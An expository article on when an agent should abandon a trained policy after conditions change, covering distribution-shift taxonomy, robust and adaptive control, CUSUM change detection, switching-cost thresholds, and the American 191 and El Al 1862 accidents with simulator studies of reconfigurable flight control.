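# When an agent should abandon its trained policy after the world has changed

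## Keeping, adjusting or leaving a trained policy

An agent, whether a pilot, an autopilot or a computer program, follows rules that fit the conditions in which it learned them, and those conditions can change while it is working. On Delta Air Lines flight 1080, an elevator, one of the hinged tail surfaces that tilt an aircraft's nose up or down, jammed at 19 degrees. Nothing in the cockpit showed the pilot what had happened, but the pilot worked out another way to fly with the controls that still moved and landed safely. Verhaegen, Kanev and colleagues (2010) describe the flight in a survey in *Fault Tolerant Flight Control*. Most of the survey's other cases, including the Chernobyl reactor and the Ariane 5 rocket that exploded in 1996, ended worse.

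Whether an agent should keep its trained policy after the world changes depends partly on the mechanisms available to it and partly on the evidence and the downsides of each option. Control engineers, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have each studied part of this question, often using different names for the same thing, so the terms need to be defined first.

### Policies and shifts

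A policy is the rule, learned or written, by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. Examples include a pilot's drills, an autopilot's control law and the neural network that steers a car. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an agent was trained in and those it now faces. These conditions are called a distribution because they vary by chance. If training included both gusty and calm days in some proportion, one more gusty day is not a shift.

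Researchers have used the term for several different mismatches. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, try to clear this up by taking apart a single step of interaction. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and a numerical reward.) The world is in a state s, the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a reward r follows. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors:

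p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

A shift has occurred when at least one factor differs from what it was. For the cases in the coming sections, three kinds matter most:

- Changed dynamics, the factor p(s′ | s, a): the same action in the same state now leads somewhere else. A jammed elevator does this, and so does ice on a road.
- Changed or false observations, the factor p(o | s): the world is as before, but a blocked probe or a dirty camera reports it differently.
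- A changed setting or task, the factors p(s) and p(r | s, a, s′): the agent starts from situations outside its training, or a different result now counts as success.

The remaining factor, p(a | s, o), shifts when the same policy network produces different action probabilities, for instance because it now runs on different hardware or at lower numerical precision.

An unfamiliar scene does not prove that the environment's dynamics have changed. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule, so the scene differs each time while the dynamics stay the same. If the obstacles start moving two cells per step, the dynamics have changed, even though any single picture of the scene may look ordinary.

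The opposite problem is a shift that doesn't show in what the agent observes. Suppose an agent starts on the left of a room 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Then the camera image becomes mirrored and, at the same time, the share of starts on the left drops to 30%. The camera still shows "left" in 70% of starts. The agent can detect the change only when it moves and the picture moves the wrong way. Engineers face a related problem. Verhaegen and colleagues point out that if faults are described as extra signals added to a system, a fault in an actuator (a part that moves something on command) can be hard to tell from a sensor fault using the record of commands and readings. A majority vote among three sensors measuring the same quantity will identify the faulty one, as long as only one is faulty.

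The type of change matters for claims of robustness. Wibowo and colleagues tested three standard learning algorithms in small simulated worlds, changing one factor at a time, and found that the algorithms' ranking depended on which factor changed. None of the earlier studies they mapped had tested a change in the observation mechanism. This is a large gap, because false readings contributed to some of the best-known accidents.

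### Robust and adaptive controllers

A robust controller is fixed and works acceptably across a stated range of conditions. An adaptive controller changes its own settings while running, according to how the system responds. An example from Verhaegen and colleagues, with some algebra added here, shows the difference.

Their system runs away from its target unless something holds it back. (Its transfer function, the engineer's summary of how output follows input, is 1/(s − 1), where s is now the usual variable of such functions and no longer a state.) The controller responds with 1.5 times the present error plus 5 times the accumulated error, and for twenty seconds the output follows a moving target. Then the actuator loses half its strength, and the output swings ever more widely. To see why, let the actuator keep a fraction k of its strength. The behaviour of the closed loop then depends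 on the equation

s² + (1.5k − 1)s + 5k = 0

and disturbances die away only if 1.5k − 1 is positive, which means k above two thirds. At k = 0.5 the condition fails, and the swings double in size about every five and a half seconds.

A designer could have doubled both of the controller's settings from the start. The stability condition would then be 3k − 1 > 0, so the loop would stay stable until the actuator had lost two thirds of its strength. This robust design needs no alarm, but the controller always reacts twice as strongly to sensor noise, even if the fault never occurs. An adaptive controller would start with the gentler settings, estimate k from the system's response, and double the settings once k had fallen to a half. However, estimating k takes time, and the swings would be growing meanwhile.

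Fault-tolerant control, the branch of engineering that keeps a system controllable after a part fails, has the same division. Passive fault-tolerant control uses one robust controller and does not need to detect faults. Active fault-tolerant control detects and diagnoses the fault, then changes the controller, either by selecting one from a set that engineers designed in advance or by computing a new one during operation.

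Verhaegen and colleagues argue that the passive approach, which keeps one fixed controller, usually covers only faults with a small effect, and that it makes little sense to degrade everyday performance for rare events. They grant that a fixed controller needs less hardware and that its simplicity can make it more reliable. That concession deserves more weight than it usually gets, because work on the active approach often fails to account for how diagnosis and control affect each other. Many designers of diagnosis methods ignore the controller acting on the system, and many designers of fault-tolerant controllers assume a perfect diagnosis, so combining their methods doesn't guarantee stability. If a vague diagnosis is wrongly interpreted, an active scheme can make the system lose stability completely, even when the fault itself was survivable.

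### Four responses

An agent that may be facing changed conditions can keep its policy, adjust it, switch to a fallback or escalate.

An agent can keep its policy if the change lies within the range where the policy still works. It then needs no alarm, diagnosis or time to adapt, and keeping the policy is often the best response to a small or passing disturbance. But the policy can fail abruptly at the edge of that range, with no sign beforehand that the edge is near. The control loop above is barely stable after the actuator loses 30% of its strength and unstable after it loses 35%.

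Adjusting a policy means changing its settings, or how it distributes its commands, while the agent keeps acting. Engineers do this with reconfigurable control, which estimates how a damaged system now behaves and redistributes commands among the parts that still work. Researchers later tried this in simulations of El Al flight 1862. *Fault Tolerant Flight Control, a Physical Model Approach*, by Lombaerts, Chu and colleagues, describes such a controller for a simulated Boeing 747 and lists demanding requirements. The controller needs to find out what each surface still does. This can take small deliberate test movements, which could destabilise a damaged aircraft if made carelessly, so Lombaerts and colleagues suggest making them only when control cannot recover without them. The controller also needs targets that the damaged aircraft can reach, or it will keep sending commands that actuators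 already at their limits can't carry out. And it needs to stay inside the safe envelope, the set of speeds, attitudes and other states within which the system can still be controlled. Lombaerts and colleagues call protecting the envelope crucial but leave most of that work to future research. The X-15 rocket plane and the Space Launch System raise the further question of how far engineers should let a controller adapt at all.

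An agent with a world model, a learned simulator of its surroundings, keeps training on stored experience, and much of that experience is out of date after the world changes. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes an agent that shrinks its store when it detects a change, so that the old data soon drop out. Until it has collected enough new data, the agent acts on a model that is partly wrong.

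A fallback is a simpler policy, prepared in advance, that an agent switches to when it judges its usual one unreliable. A car's fallback might be to slow to a stop. In a more ambitious version, the agent stores a separate policy for each set of conditions it has met. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) traces that line of work. One early system, RL-CD, kept a model of each environment and identified the current one by checking which model predicted best. A later one, MBCD, made a new policy whenever conditions were new and reused an old policy when its conditions returned. Stored policies help only if the present change resembles an earlier one and the agent picks the right policy. A plain fallback requires a less precise diagnosis of the change but usually performs worse. Either kind of fallback has to work after the change, and it is easy to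 overlook that fallbacks often depend on the same part as the main policy. For example, a car that pulls over when its cameras fail needs another way to find the side of the road.

Escalation is reporting a problem to a person or another system and asking it to decide or take over. It falls outside the division into passive and active control. It requires someone who is reachable, can understand the situation in the time left, and has working controls or the authority to give orders. The agent also needs something tolerable to do in the meantime, so escalation and a fallback often go together. The quality of the report matters a lot, because a person who takes over with no account of what went wrong has to start the diagnosis from nothing, as the pilot of Delta 1080 did.

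### From a residual to an alarm

Adjusting, switching and escalating all begin with a suspicion that something has changed. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that detecting the change and choosing the response are separate steps. An agent can be good at detecting changes and still choose its responses badly.

Detecting a change starts with the residual, the difference between what the agent observed and what its model predicted. The residuals normally scatter around zero, but they shift when a change makes the model's predictions wrong. Lombaerts and colleagues' controller starts re-estimating the aircraft's behaviour when the average squared residual exceeds a preset level.

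A false alarm is a report of a change when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the time between a change and the alarm that reports it. Making a detector more sensitive shortens the delay but produces more false alarms.

The simplest rule is to raise an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds some limit. Walter Shewhart's control charts, which factories used from the 1920s and 1930s on, work this way. If the residuals in normal running are independent and follow a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation of one, a limit of about 3.7 gives one false alarm per 10,000 samples. If a fault then raises the mean by one standard deviation, the alarm comes after about 300 samples on average. The delay is this long because the rule tests each residual separately and so discards nearly all the evidence, including residuals of 1.5 or 2 that are each mildly suspicious.

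A better rule keeps count, and the unit of its count is the log-likelihood ratio. For each new residual x, the detector asks how probable x would be if the change had happened, how probable it would be if it had not, and takes the logarithm of the ratio:

l = ln [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ]

Here f₀ is the distribution of residuals before the change and f₁ the distribution after it. For a rise of one standard deviation, the formula reduces to l = x − 0.5. A residual of 2 adds 1.5 to the evidence for a change, a residual of 0.5 adds nothing, and a residual of −1 subtracts 1.5. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* relies throughout on the fact that the average of l is negative before the change and positive after it. In this example, the averages are −0.5 and +0.5.

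If one simply added up the ratios, the sum would sink during a long uneventful period, and a later fault would first have to climb out of the hole. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the rule now known as CUSUM, for cumulative sum, which does not let the sum fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + l_t), with an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h

Suppose the residuals are 0.3, −1.1, 0.9, 1.8, 0.2, 2.1 and 1.4. The ratios are then −0.2, −1.6, 0.4, 1.3, −0.3, 1.6 and 0.9, and S goes 0, 0, 0.4, 1.7, 1.4, 3.0, 3.9. No single residual would have set off Shewhart's alarm, but S is climbing, and a few more residuals like the last ones would take it past a threshold of, say, 9. A thousand earlier samples from before any change would have made no difference, because they would have left S near zero.

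### How long detection takes

In 1971 Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, worked out how good such a rule can be. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, measured delay in the most pessimistic way, for the worst possible moment of change and the worst possible run of data before it. Among all rules with a given average time γ between false alarms, the smallest achievable delay, when γ is large, is roughly

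delay ≈ ln γ / D

and CUSUM with the threshold h = ln γ achieves it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one, which is simply the average of l once the change has happened. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, go through the proof and add that George Moustakides showed in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, at every false-alarm rate.

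*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies CUSUM to false statements in language model output, explains the formula in words. Each sample after the change adds D units of evidence on average. To keep false alarms as rare as one in γ samples, the detector has to collect ln γ units before it stops. The delay, in samples, is therefore ln γ divided by D.

When the mean of a bell curve moves by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. With one false alarm per 10,000 samples, ln γ is 9.2, so a shift of one standard deviation (D = 0.5) takes about 18 samples to detect, and a shift of half a standard deviation (D = 0.125) takes about 74.

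These figures are approximate and tend to overestimate the delay. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) reports simulations of a closely related rule, for a shift of one standard deviation, in which delays were about three samples shorter than theory predicted, for example 13.9 against 16.6. Part of the reason is that setting h = ln γ is cautious and makes false alarms several times rarer than the designer asked for. If h is lowered until false alarms average exactly one per 10,000 samples, a standard correction by David Siegmund puts the two delays at about 15 and 49. Designers who need exact figures can solve integral equations for them, as *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) does. Independence is also a strong assumption, because in most machines each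 residual resembles the last. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) reports simulations with correlated data in which the true delay and the formula's value both rose as false alarms became rarer, with a constant gap between them.

Under this formula, making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. At ten samples a second, one false alarm per 10,000 samples is one every 17 minutes, too often for any pilot to accept. One a year means γ of about 315 million, but for a shift of one standard deviation the delay grows only from 18 samples to 39, or from about two seconds to four. Halving the size of the shift, however, makes the delay four times as long, so the best way to get a faster alarm is usually to use a signal in which the change stands out more. The language-model study estimates a divergence of 3.5 units per token (a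 token is a word or piece of a word) from the 33 signals it tracks. At one false alarm per hundred tokens, the minimum delay is then little more than one token.

Whether two seconds or seven is fast enough depends on the system. In the control loop with the weakened actuator, swings grow by about a quarter in 1.8 seconds (18 samples) and to two and a half times their original size in 7.4 seconds (74 samples).

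### When nobody knows what kind of change to expect

All of this assumes that f₁, the distribution after the change, is known. Usually it isn't, because f₁ depends on what broke.

A wrong guess about the change can delay or prevent its detection. Suppose the detector uses l = x − 0.5, the right formula for a rise of one standard deviation, but the true rise is half that. The average of l after the change is then zero, so the sum has no upward drift and reaches the threshold only through random fluctuation. With a still smaller rise, the sum drifts down, as it would if nothing had happened. If the mean falls by one standard deviation, the average of l is −1.5 and the sum drifts down even faster than in normal running, so a serious fault can make an alarm less likely.

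Statisticians have several ways to handle a shift of unknown size. One is to try every size at each step and use whichever fits the recent data best (the generalised likelihood ratio). Another is to take a weighted average over all sizes. Lorden showed that the first method matches the delay formula for every size of shift when false alarms are rare. In that limit, not knowing the size adds no delay, though the method does less well outside it. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that neither method can be computed as a simple running sum, and that both need the whole past record, or at least a carefully chosen window of it. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) addresses how much past data to use in predicting what the changed world looks like. A short window gives a noisy estimate, and a long one mixes in data from before the change.

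Another approach is to design the detector for the least favourable change, which is roughly the one hardest to tell from normal running. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) shows that an ordinary CUSUM built for that change gives the best guarantee over the whole family of possible changes. When the actual change is more obvious, this detector is slower than one built for that change. For example, a detector built for a shift of half a standard deviation takes about 25 samples to report a shift of one, against 18 for a detector built for the larger shift. The extra delay seems modest, but the designer still has to specify the family, and the guarantee doesn't cover changes outside it. Lubenia and Banerjee (2026), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*, extend the approach to observers who, like many real agents,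 can make only one kind of measurement at a time and are limited in how often they can use each.

A learning agent's prediction errors change as it learns, so a fixed threshold produces false alarms from the learning alone. The agent in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* instead compares its latest errors with a rolling average of recent ones. Slow drift moves the average too, so only a sudden jump sets off the alarm. This is a sensible fix, but it also misses slow damage. Verhaegen and colleagues describe such gradual faults, often a result of ageing, as harder to detect than sudden ones, though also less severe.

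### When switching pays

An alarm is only evidence of a change, so the agent needs to know how probable a change must be before leaving the policy is worth it. In the 1960s Albert Shiryaev solved a version of this problem in which the change has the same small chance of happening at every step. The best rule is to stop as soon as the probability that the change has already happened exceeds a fixed level, as Karunamuni and Zhang summarise it in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*. The right level depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with detecting the change late.

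Take an agent with one fallback, and give each outcome a cost in arbitrary units.

| | The world has changed | The world has not changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with the policy | 100 | 0 |
| Switch to the fallback | 40 | 5 |

Let p be the probability that the world has changed. Staying costs 100p on average, and switching costs 40p + 5(1 − p). Switching is cheaper when

100p > 40p + 5(1 − p), that is 65p > 5, or p > 0.077

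so the agent should switch once the probability of a change passes about 8%. More generally, the threshold is the cost of a needless switch divided by the sum of that cost and the benefit of a needed one, here 5 / (5 + 60).

This threshold is lower than most people would guess. An agent that switches at exactly this point will do so needlessly twelve times out of thirteen, but switching is still the right decision. Operators who see a dozen pointless stops for each useful one may disable the fallback, so the loss of 5 assigned to a needless switch should include that risk. If the loss is 20 instead, the threshold rises to 25%.

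Next, suppose the change has damaged the fallback too, so that switching in a changed world brings a loss of 95. A needed switch now reduces the loss by only 5, which equals the loss from a needless switch, so the threshold is 50%. An agent with a poor fallback should therefore be slower to leave its policy, even when staying is very dangerous. Reaching 50% rather than 8% takes less extra evidence than it might seem. If the prior probability of a change is one in a thousand, reaching 8% takes about 4.4 units of log-likelihood and reaching 50% takes 6.9. For a shift of one standard deviation, these take roughly 9 and 14 samples.

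The agent can also wait for more evidence. Below the threshold for switching, waiting adds no expected loss, because the agent would keep its policy anyway. Above the threshold, waiting may prevent an unnecessary switch, but it does extra harm, d, if the world has changed. Suppose the probability of change, p, is 20% and the fallback is sound. Switching at once gives an average loss of 12. If one more look could settle the matter for certain, the agent would switch only when necessary, and the average loss before counting any harm from the delay would be 8. The look therefore saves 4 on average, while the delay adds an average harm of 0.2d, so waiting is better if d is less than 20. This limit falls as the agent becomes surer that the world has changed, to 5 at p = 50% and about half a unit at p = 90%.

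These limits are generous, because real evidence arrives gradually and is seldom conclusive. For escalation, the same calculation compares the harm done while a person reads the situation with the value of what that person knows and the agent does not. The calculation also assumes that the agent can still switch after waiting. If the aircraft has left its safe envelope by then, the agent cannot switch, and keeping the trained policy for those extra seconds was an irreversible error, one that no later action can correct. A proof about agents that ask for help, discussed later, starts from errors of this kind.

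On the same figures, effort is probably better spent on a fallback that survives the change than on better detection. With the damaged fallback and p at 50%, staying and switching both have an average loss of 50. A perfect detector would reduce that to 47.5, while an intact fallback would reduce it to 22.5 with no improvement in detection.

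## American 191 and El Al 1862, flown at normal speeds after damage

Engines tore away from a wing on both American Airlines flight 191 and El Al flight 1862. Both aircraft could still fly, but their crews lost control as they slowed towards speeds that would have been safe in an undamaged aircraft.

### American 191

On 25 May 1979, flight 191, a three-engined McDonnell Douglas DC-10, was taking off from Chicago for Los Angeles in clear weather. As the nose came up, the left engine and its pylon (the strut that holds the engine to the wing) broke off, passed over the wing and fell onto the runway. The crew could no longer stop safely, so they rightly continued the takeoff. The aircraft crashed 31 seconds after leaving the runway, killing all 271 people aboard and two on the ground.

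The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979) traces the break to maintenance eight weeks earlier. Mechanics had cracked the pylon's rear attachment while using a forklift to remove the engine and pylon as one unit, a method that saved about 200 working hours per aircraft.

A DC-10 can climb without one engine, but the pylon also cut hydraulic lines in the front of the left wing. Fluid in those lines held out the slats, panels along the wing's front edge that help it produce lift at low speed. The slats had no other lock, so when the fluid escaped, the airflow pushed the outer left slats back in, while those on the right wing stayed out. The left wing now stalled, or lost much of its lift, at 159 knots instead of 124.

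The airline's procedure after an engine failure was to climb to 800 feet at a speed called V2, which was 153 knots that day. *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, the account of the accident by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, points out that V2 is based on the assumption that the aircraft has lost only the thrust of one engine and that its wings lift as before. V2 was 29 knots above the stall speed of an undamaged aircraft, but six knots below the stall speed of this one.

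| | Knots |
|---|---|
| Stall speed with all slats out | 124 |
| V2, the prescribed climb speed | 153 |
| Stall speed of the damaged left wing | 159 |
| V2 + 10, a steady climb in the simulator | 163 |
| Highest speed flight 191 reached | 172 |

Flight 191 left the runway at 159 knots and reached 172 knots nine seconds later. The first officer was following the flight director, an instrument whose bars show how high to hold the nose. The bars indicated 14 degrees, and at that angle the aircraft slowed back toward V2 by about a knot per second. Twenty seconds after lift-off, at 325 feet and 159 knots, the left wing stalled. The aircraft kept rolling left although the pilot was applying more and more right aileron and rudder.

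The crew had almost no way of knowing that the wing had changed. They could not see it from the cockpit. Losing the engine also cut off the generator that powered the captain's instruments, the light that warns when slats disagree, and the stickshaker, a motor that rattles the control column before a stall. The aircraft had only one stickshaker, on the captain's side, because a second was optional. One of the two stall-warning computers still had power, but it received no information about the left wing's slats. The crew could have restored some of the power with switches, but the flight engineer would have had to unfasten a belt and get up to reach one of them. The NTSB did not criticise the crew for leaving the switches alone.

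The loss of the captain's instruments gave the crew one clue that something worse than an engine failure had happened. After an ordinary engine failure, the other generators take over the load and those instruments keep working. However, the clue did not point to the slats, and the crew had 20 seconds to work out what it meant while flying the aircraft.

### What a higher speed would have done

Thirteen pilots later flew about 70 take-offs in a simulator that reproduced the damage. All those who copied flight 191's control movements and nose angle lost control, as did those who followed the flight director. The roll always began at 159 knots. Flight 191's crew had raised the nose unusually slowly, which gave them extra speed at lift-off. Simulator pilots who raised it at the standard rate had less speed to lose and began to roll below 100 feet. But when pilots ignored the flight director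 and held V2 + 10 knots, the aircraft climbed steadily.

Many of the pilots also recovered after the roll had begun, by lowering the nose and gaining speed. If they then raised the nose back to the 14 degrees the bars indicated, the aircraft rolled again. The pilots, who knew what had happened at Chicago, agreed that nobody could reasonably have expected the crew to recognise the roll as a stall, and the NTSB accepted this. In a separate series of about 84 simulated take-offs, the FAA retracted the same slats but left every warning working, and none of the pilots had trouble controlling the aircraft. That suggests the missing warnings mattered more than the missing lift, though pilots testing slats are more alert to slat problems than an airline crew would be.

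Holding the speed the crew already had would have been a robust response in the sense used earlier. Its drawback is a somewhat shallower climb, which matters if there are obstacles ahead. By the earlier rule for when to switch, a response with so small a drawback when the wing is sound is worth choosing even if wing damage is very unlikely. But only the people who write procedures can make that calculation. The crew had 11 seconds between their highest speed and the stall, and no reason to suspect the wing.

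American Airlines changed its procedure on 23 July 1979. If an engine failed at or below V2, crews were still to fly V2. If it failed above V2, they were to hold their speed at the time of failure, up to V2 + 10, and ignore flight director commands to fly V2. The change was an improvement for engine failures in the climb, but it probably would not have been enough for flight 191. The engine came off about a second before lift-off, at no more than V2 + 6, so the new procedure would have prescribed a speed between 153 and 159 knots, no faster than the damaged wing's stall speed.

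The NTSB left the question more open, asking the FAA to examine whether crews could climb at up to V2 + 10 without losing too much clearance over obstacles, and to change the logic of flight directors to match. In July 1979 the FAA also required that the stall-warning system receive slat positions from both wings, and it then proposed a second stickshaker for the first officer.

### El Al 1862

On 4 October 1992 a Boeing 747 freighter, El Al flight 1862, lost both engines on its right wing soon after leaving Amsterdam. The inner engine broke away because of metal fatigue and overload, and knocked off the outer one. The front of the wing tore open and part of the hydraulic system failed. The crew turned back, flew right-hand circuits to lose height, and lost control while lining up with the runway for the second time. The aircraft crashed into a block of flats in the Bijlmermeer, a suburb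 of Amsterdam, and 43 people died.

The El Al crew had about eight minutes, compared with half a minute at Chicago, and could feel in the controls that the aircraft was badly damaged. Smaili, Breeman and colleagues (2013) report in *A Benchmark for Fault Tolerant Flight Control Evaluation* that, according to the flight recorder, straight flight took full rudder, 60 to 70% of the control wheel's travel and high thrust from the two remaining engines, even at about 260 knots. The crew did not know how much slower they could fly without losing control.

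Slowing down hurt them in two ways. The force from a rudder or aileron falls with the square of the speed, while the turning effect of two engines on one side does not fall. A slower aircraft also has to meet the air at a steeper angle, and at steep angles the airflow broke away from the torn part of the wing. Smaili, Breeman and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Flight Control Systems Evaluation for Loss-of-Control Recovery and Prevention*, estimate that the damage added about 10% to the drag at shallow angles and 20 to 30% at steep ones. Adding thrust to overcome this drag pushed the aircraft harder to the right, because all the thrust came from the left wing, and used up control that was already short.

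These estimates come from a reconstruction that Delft University of Technology and the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR began in 1997. The recorder's tape had broken in four places and held only one reading per second. The researchers fed the pilots' recorded control movements into a computer model of the aircraft and used a correcting signal to bring the model's motion closer to the recorded motion. A larger signal meant a less accurate model. They checked the method on the first minutes of the flight, before the engines came off, and found a close match. Then they adjusted the model's wing damage to make the correcting signal as small as possible.

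According to Smaili and colleagues, the Netherlands Accident Investigation Bureau judged a successful landing highly improbable, though it did not know the true extent of the damage. In the reconstruction, the aircraft could just hold its height at 260 knots and 317 tonnes. The model predicts that if the crew had dumped fuel to bring it down to 262 tonnes, it could have flown an approach at 200 to 210 knots, for a very fast landing or a ditching. The Delft and NLR researchers therefore call the aircraft recoverable, provided the crew used control strategies outside their training.

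The two verdicts are closer than they sound. The reconstruction shows what a pilot who knew the damaged aircraft's limits might have done, but flight 1862's crew had no way to know them. It also extrapolates to a lighter weight than the real aircraft ever reached. A Boeing 747 that lost one engine near Anchorage in 1993 did land, with full rudder and the remaining engine on that side pushed beyond its normal limit. Flight 1862, however, had no engine left on its damaged side. At most, the evidence supports the view that flight 1862 had a narrow safe envelope and left it when it slowed down. Crews can look for the edge of the envelope by slowing down while still high, as some did in later cases.

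### How a reconfigurable controller flies a damaged aircraft

Between 2004 and 2008, thirteen European companies, laboratories and universities used the reconstructed aircraft to test reconfigurable control, working within the Group for Aeronautical Research and Technology in Europe (GARTEUR). Their shared simulation included six kinds of failure, from a stuck elevator to the loss of the whole tail fin. The flight 1862 case was the most closely validated. The group developed several controllers, and the Delft team's has the fullest published results. Lombaerts, Smaili and colleagues (2010) explain how it works in *Piloted Simulator Evaluation Results of New Fault-Tolerant Flight Control Algorithm*.

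The controller first combines readings from air-data sensors, gyroscopes, accelerometers, a compass and satellite navigation to estimate the aircraft's motion, the wind and the sensors' errors. It then calculates the total forces and turning moments on the aircraft from the estimated motion.

It then identifies the aircraft's new behaviour. It starts with a model from wind tunnels and computer calculations, and corrects the model's coefficients with every new reading so that they fit the calculated forces. In a much simplified form, for rolling only, the model is

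roll acceleration = a + b·δ

where δ is the deflection of the ailerons in degrees, b is the effect of each degree, and a is the roll that happens with the ailerons centred. In a sound aircraft a is close to zero. Suppose b is 0.5 before the damage. Afterwards, a damaged right wing and missing right engines roll the aircraft to the right, so that a = −3 and b = 0.25, with positive values meaning a roll to the left. (The figures are invented, and the accelerations are in degrees per second squared.)

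The controller can estimate a and b separately only if the ailerons move. If 12 degrees of aileron hold the wings level, a = −3 and b = 0.25 fit as well as a = −6 and b = 0.5. If the ailerons then move to 16 degrees, the first pair predicts an acceleration of 1 and the second an acceleration of 2, so the measured acceleration shows which pair is correct. In the simulator, the pilots' ordinary corrections just after the failure moved the ailerons enough that the Delft controller needed no separate test phase.

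The next step is nonlinear dynamic inversion. The controller takes the acceleration ν that it wants and solves the model backwards for the deflection that will produce it:

δ = (ν − a) / b

For a gentle roll to the left (ν = 1), the undamaged model gives a command of 2 degrees. If the controller still used that model after the damage, 2 degrees would produce −3 + 0.25 × 2 = −2.5, and the aircraft would roll right when the pilot asked for left. With the new model, the controller commands 16 degrees and the aircraft rolls as the pilot intended. Inversion is very sensitive to a wrong model, so the Delft team combined it with continuous identification.

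The real controller does the same calculation for roll, pitch and yaw together. Ailerons also yaw an aircraft and rudders also roll it, so b becomes a table of effects, and the controller redistributes the commands by solving for all the deflections at once. After a rudder moved to its limit in the simulator, the ailerons and spoilers (panels on top of the wing) took over countering both roll and yaw. After the engine loss, the controller used more rudder and slightly less aileron than human pilots did.

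The redistribution was still limited in the version that pilots tested. All the ailerons and spoilers moved together in a fixed pattern, as did the elevators and the two rudders, and the team left more flexible use of these surfaces to later work. The controller also did not use the engines to steer.

Inversion also cannot create control that the aircraft no longer has. Suppose the ailerons in the example stop at 20 degrees. Holding the wings level at 270 knots takes 12 degrees of aileron. As the aircraft slows, b shrinks with the square of the speed, and at 209 knots holding the wings level takes all 20 degrees. If the pilot adds a fifth more thrust and a grows in proportion, the lowest speed at which the ailerons can hold the wings level rises to 229 knots. The pilot's wheel stays centred throughout, because the controller supplies the aileron deflection by itself.

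### Pilots in the simulator

Six airline pilots flew the trials in Delft's moving simulator in 2008. Five of them rated how the aircraft handled. These five were all qualified on the Boeing 747 and averaged about 15,000 flying hours. Each pilot flew with both the ordinary and the reconfigurable controls, and half started with the ordinary ones. The sessions covered the undamaged aircraft, the flight 1862 engine loss, and a runaway rudder or stabilizer (the part of the tail that trims the aircraft in pitch).

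Each run began at 2,000 feet. After the failure, the pilot steadied the aircraft, climbed 500 feet, banked 20 degrees each way, and then followed the radio beams towards the runway. The damaged El Al aircraft flew this last part at 270 and then 220 knots, compared with about 170 for the others. After each part, the pilots gave ratings on the standard ten-point Cooper–Harper scale, where lower is better. Ratings of 1 to 3 are level 1, 4 to 6 are level 2, and 7 to 9 are level 3.

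| | Ordinary controls | Reconfigurable controls |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Flight 1862 engine loss | Level 2 | About level 1 |
| Runaway rudder | Level 2, falling to 3 in turning tasks | About level 2 |

The pilots also had to work less with the reconfigurable controls. After the engine loss, pilots using ordinary controls had to turn the wheel so far that it hid the main instruments. The reconfigurable controls reduced average forces and movements in nearly every comparison. The one exception was pedal force after the engine loss, because one pilot had misunderstood what the pedals now did. Results improved less with the runaway rudder because the controller stopped unwanted turning but did not return the aircraft to its original attitude. The pilots disliked flying with a steady tilt or sideslip that their own inputs did not explain.

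Lombaerts and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few pilots and runs for a full statistical analysis. For the engine loss, though, the ratings, measured forces and pilots' comments are consistent with one another, so it seems safe to conclude that the controller made the damaged aircraft easier to fly.

It is less clear whether the reconfigurable controls made the aircraft safer. In one run with these controls and the El Al damage, the pilot let the speed fall well below what pilots with ordinary controls had allowed. At roughly 200 knots the aircraft began rolling to the right, and the pilot could hardly stop it. Opening the throttles made the roll worse because only the left engines remained. The pilot regained control after a struggle, but by then the aircraft was too far out of position to line up with the runway.

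That run came close to repeating the accident, and the controller helped cause this. With ordinary controls, a pilot holding full rudder and two thirds of the wheel can feel that little control is left, but the reconfigurable controller removed the effort that gives this warning. *Intelligent Flight Control Systems Evaluation* describes the same danger of an abrupt loss of control when the surfaces reach their stops, and recommends that such systems show the pilot the limits of the remaining safe envelope. Its summary nevertheless states that the pilots had no difficulty making a safe approach and landing, which is hard to reconcile with this run.

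Every run stopped at 500 feet, before landing, because the researchers had no reliable model of the damaged aircraft close to the ground. For the El Al case, they also had no reliable model with the wheels down or the flaps extended further. They assumed that a pilot who brought the aircraft steadily to the runway could land it. That assumption is plausible at 170 knots, but it needs a good deal more evidence at 220.

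### NASA's F-15 flights

By then NASA had flown reconfigurable control, testing what it called a self-repairing control system on an F-15 fighter in 1989 and 1990. Its later Intelligent Flight Control System programme, also on an F-15, used some neural networks that engineers had trained beforehand and others that learned in flight.

Unlike the Delft controller, the controllers with networks that learned in flight kept their old model of the aircraft. They compared the aircraft's response with the one the pilot had asked for, and the network learned a correction to reduce the difference. This method does not require diagnosing the damage, but it also produces no description of the damaged aircraft for working out new limits.

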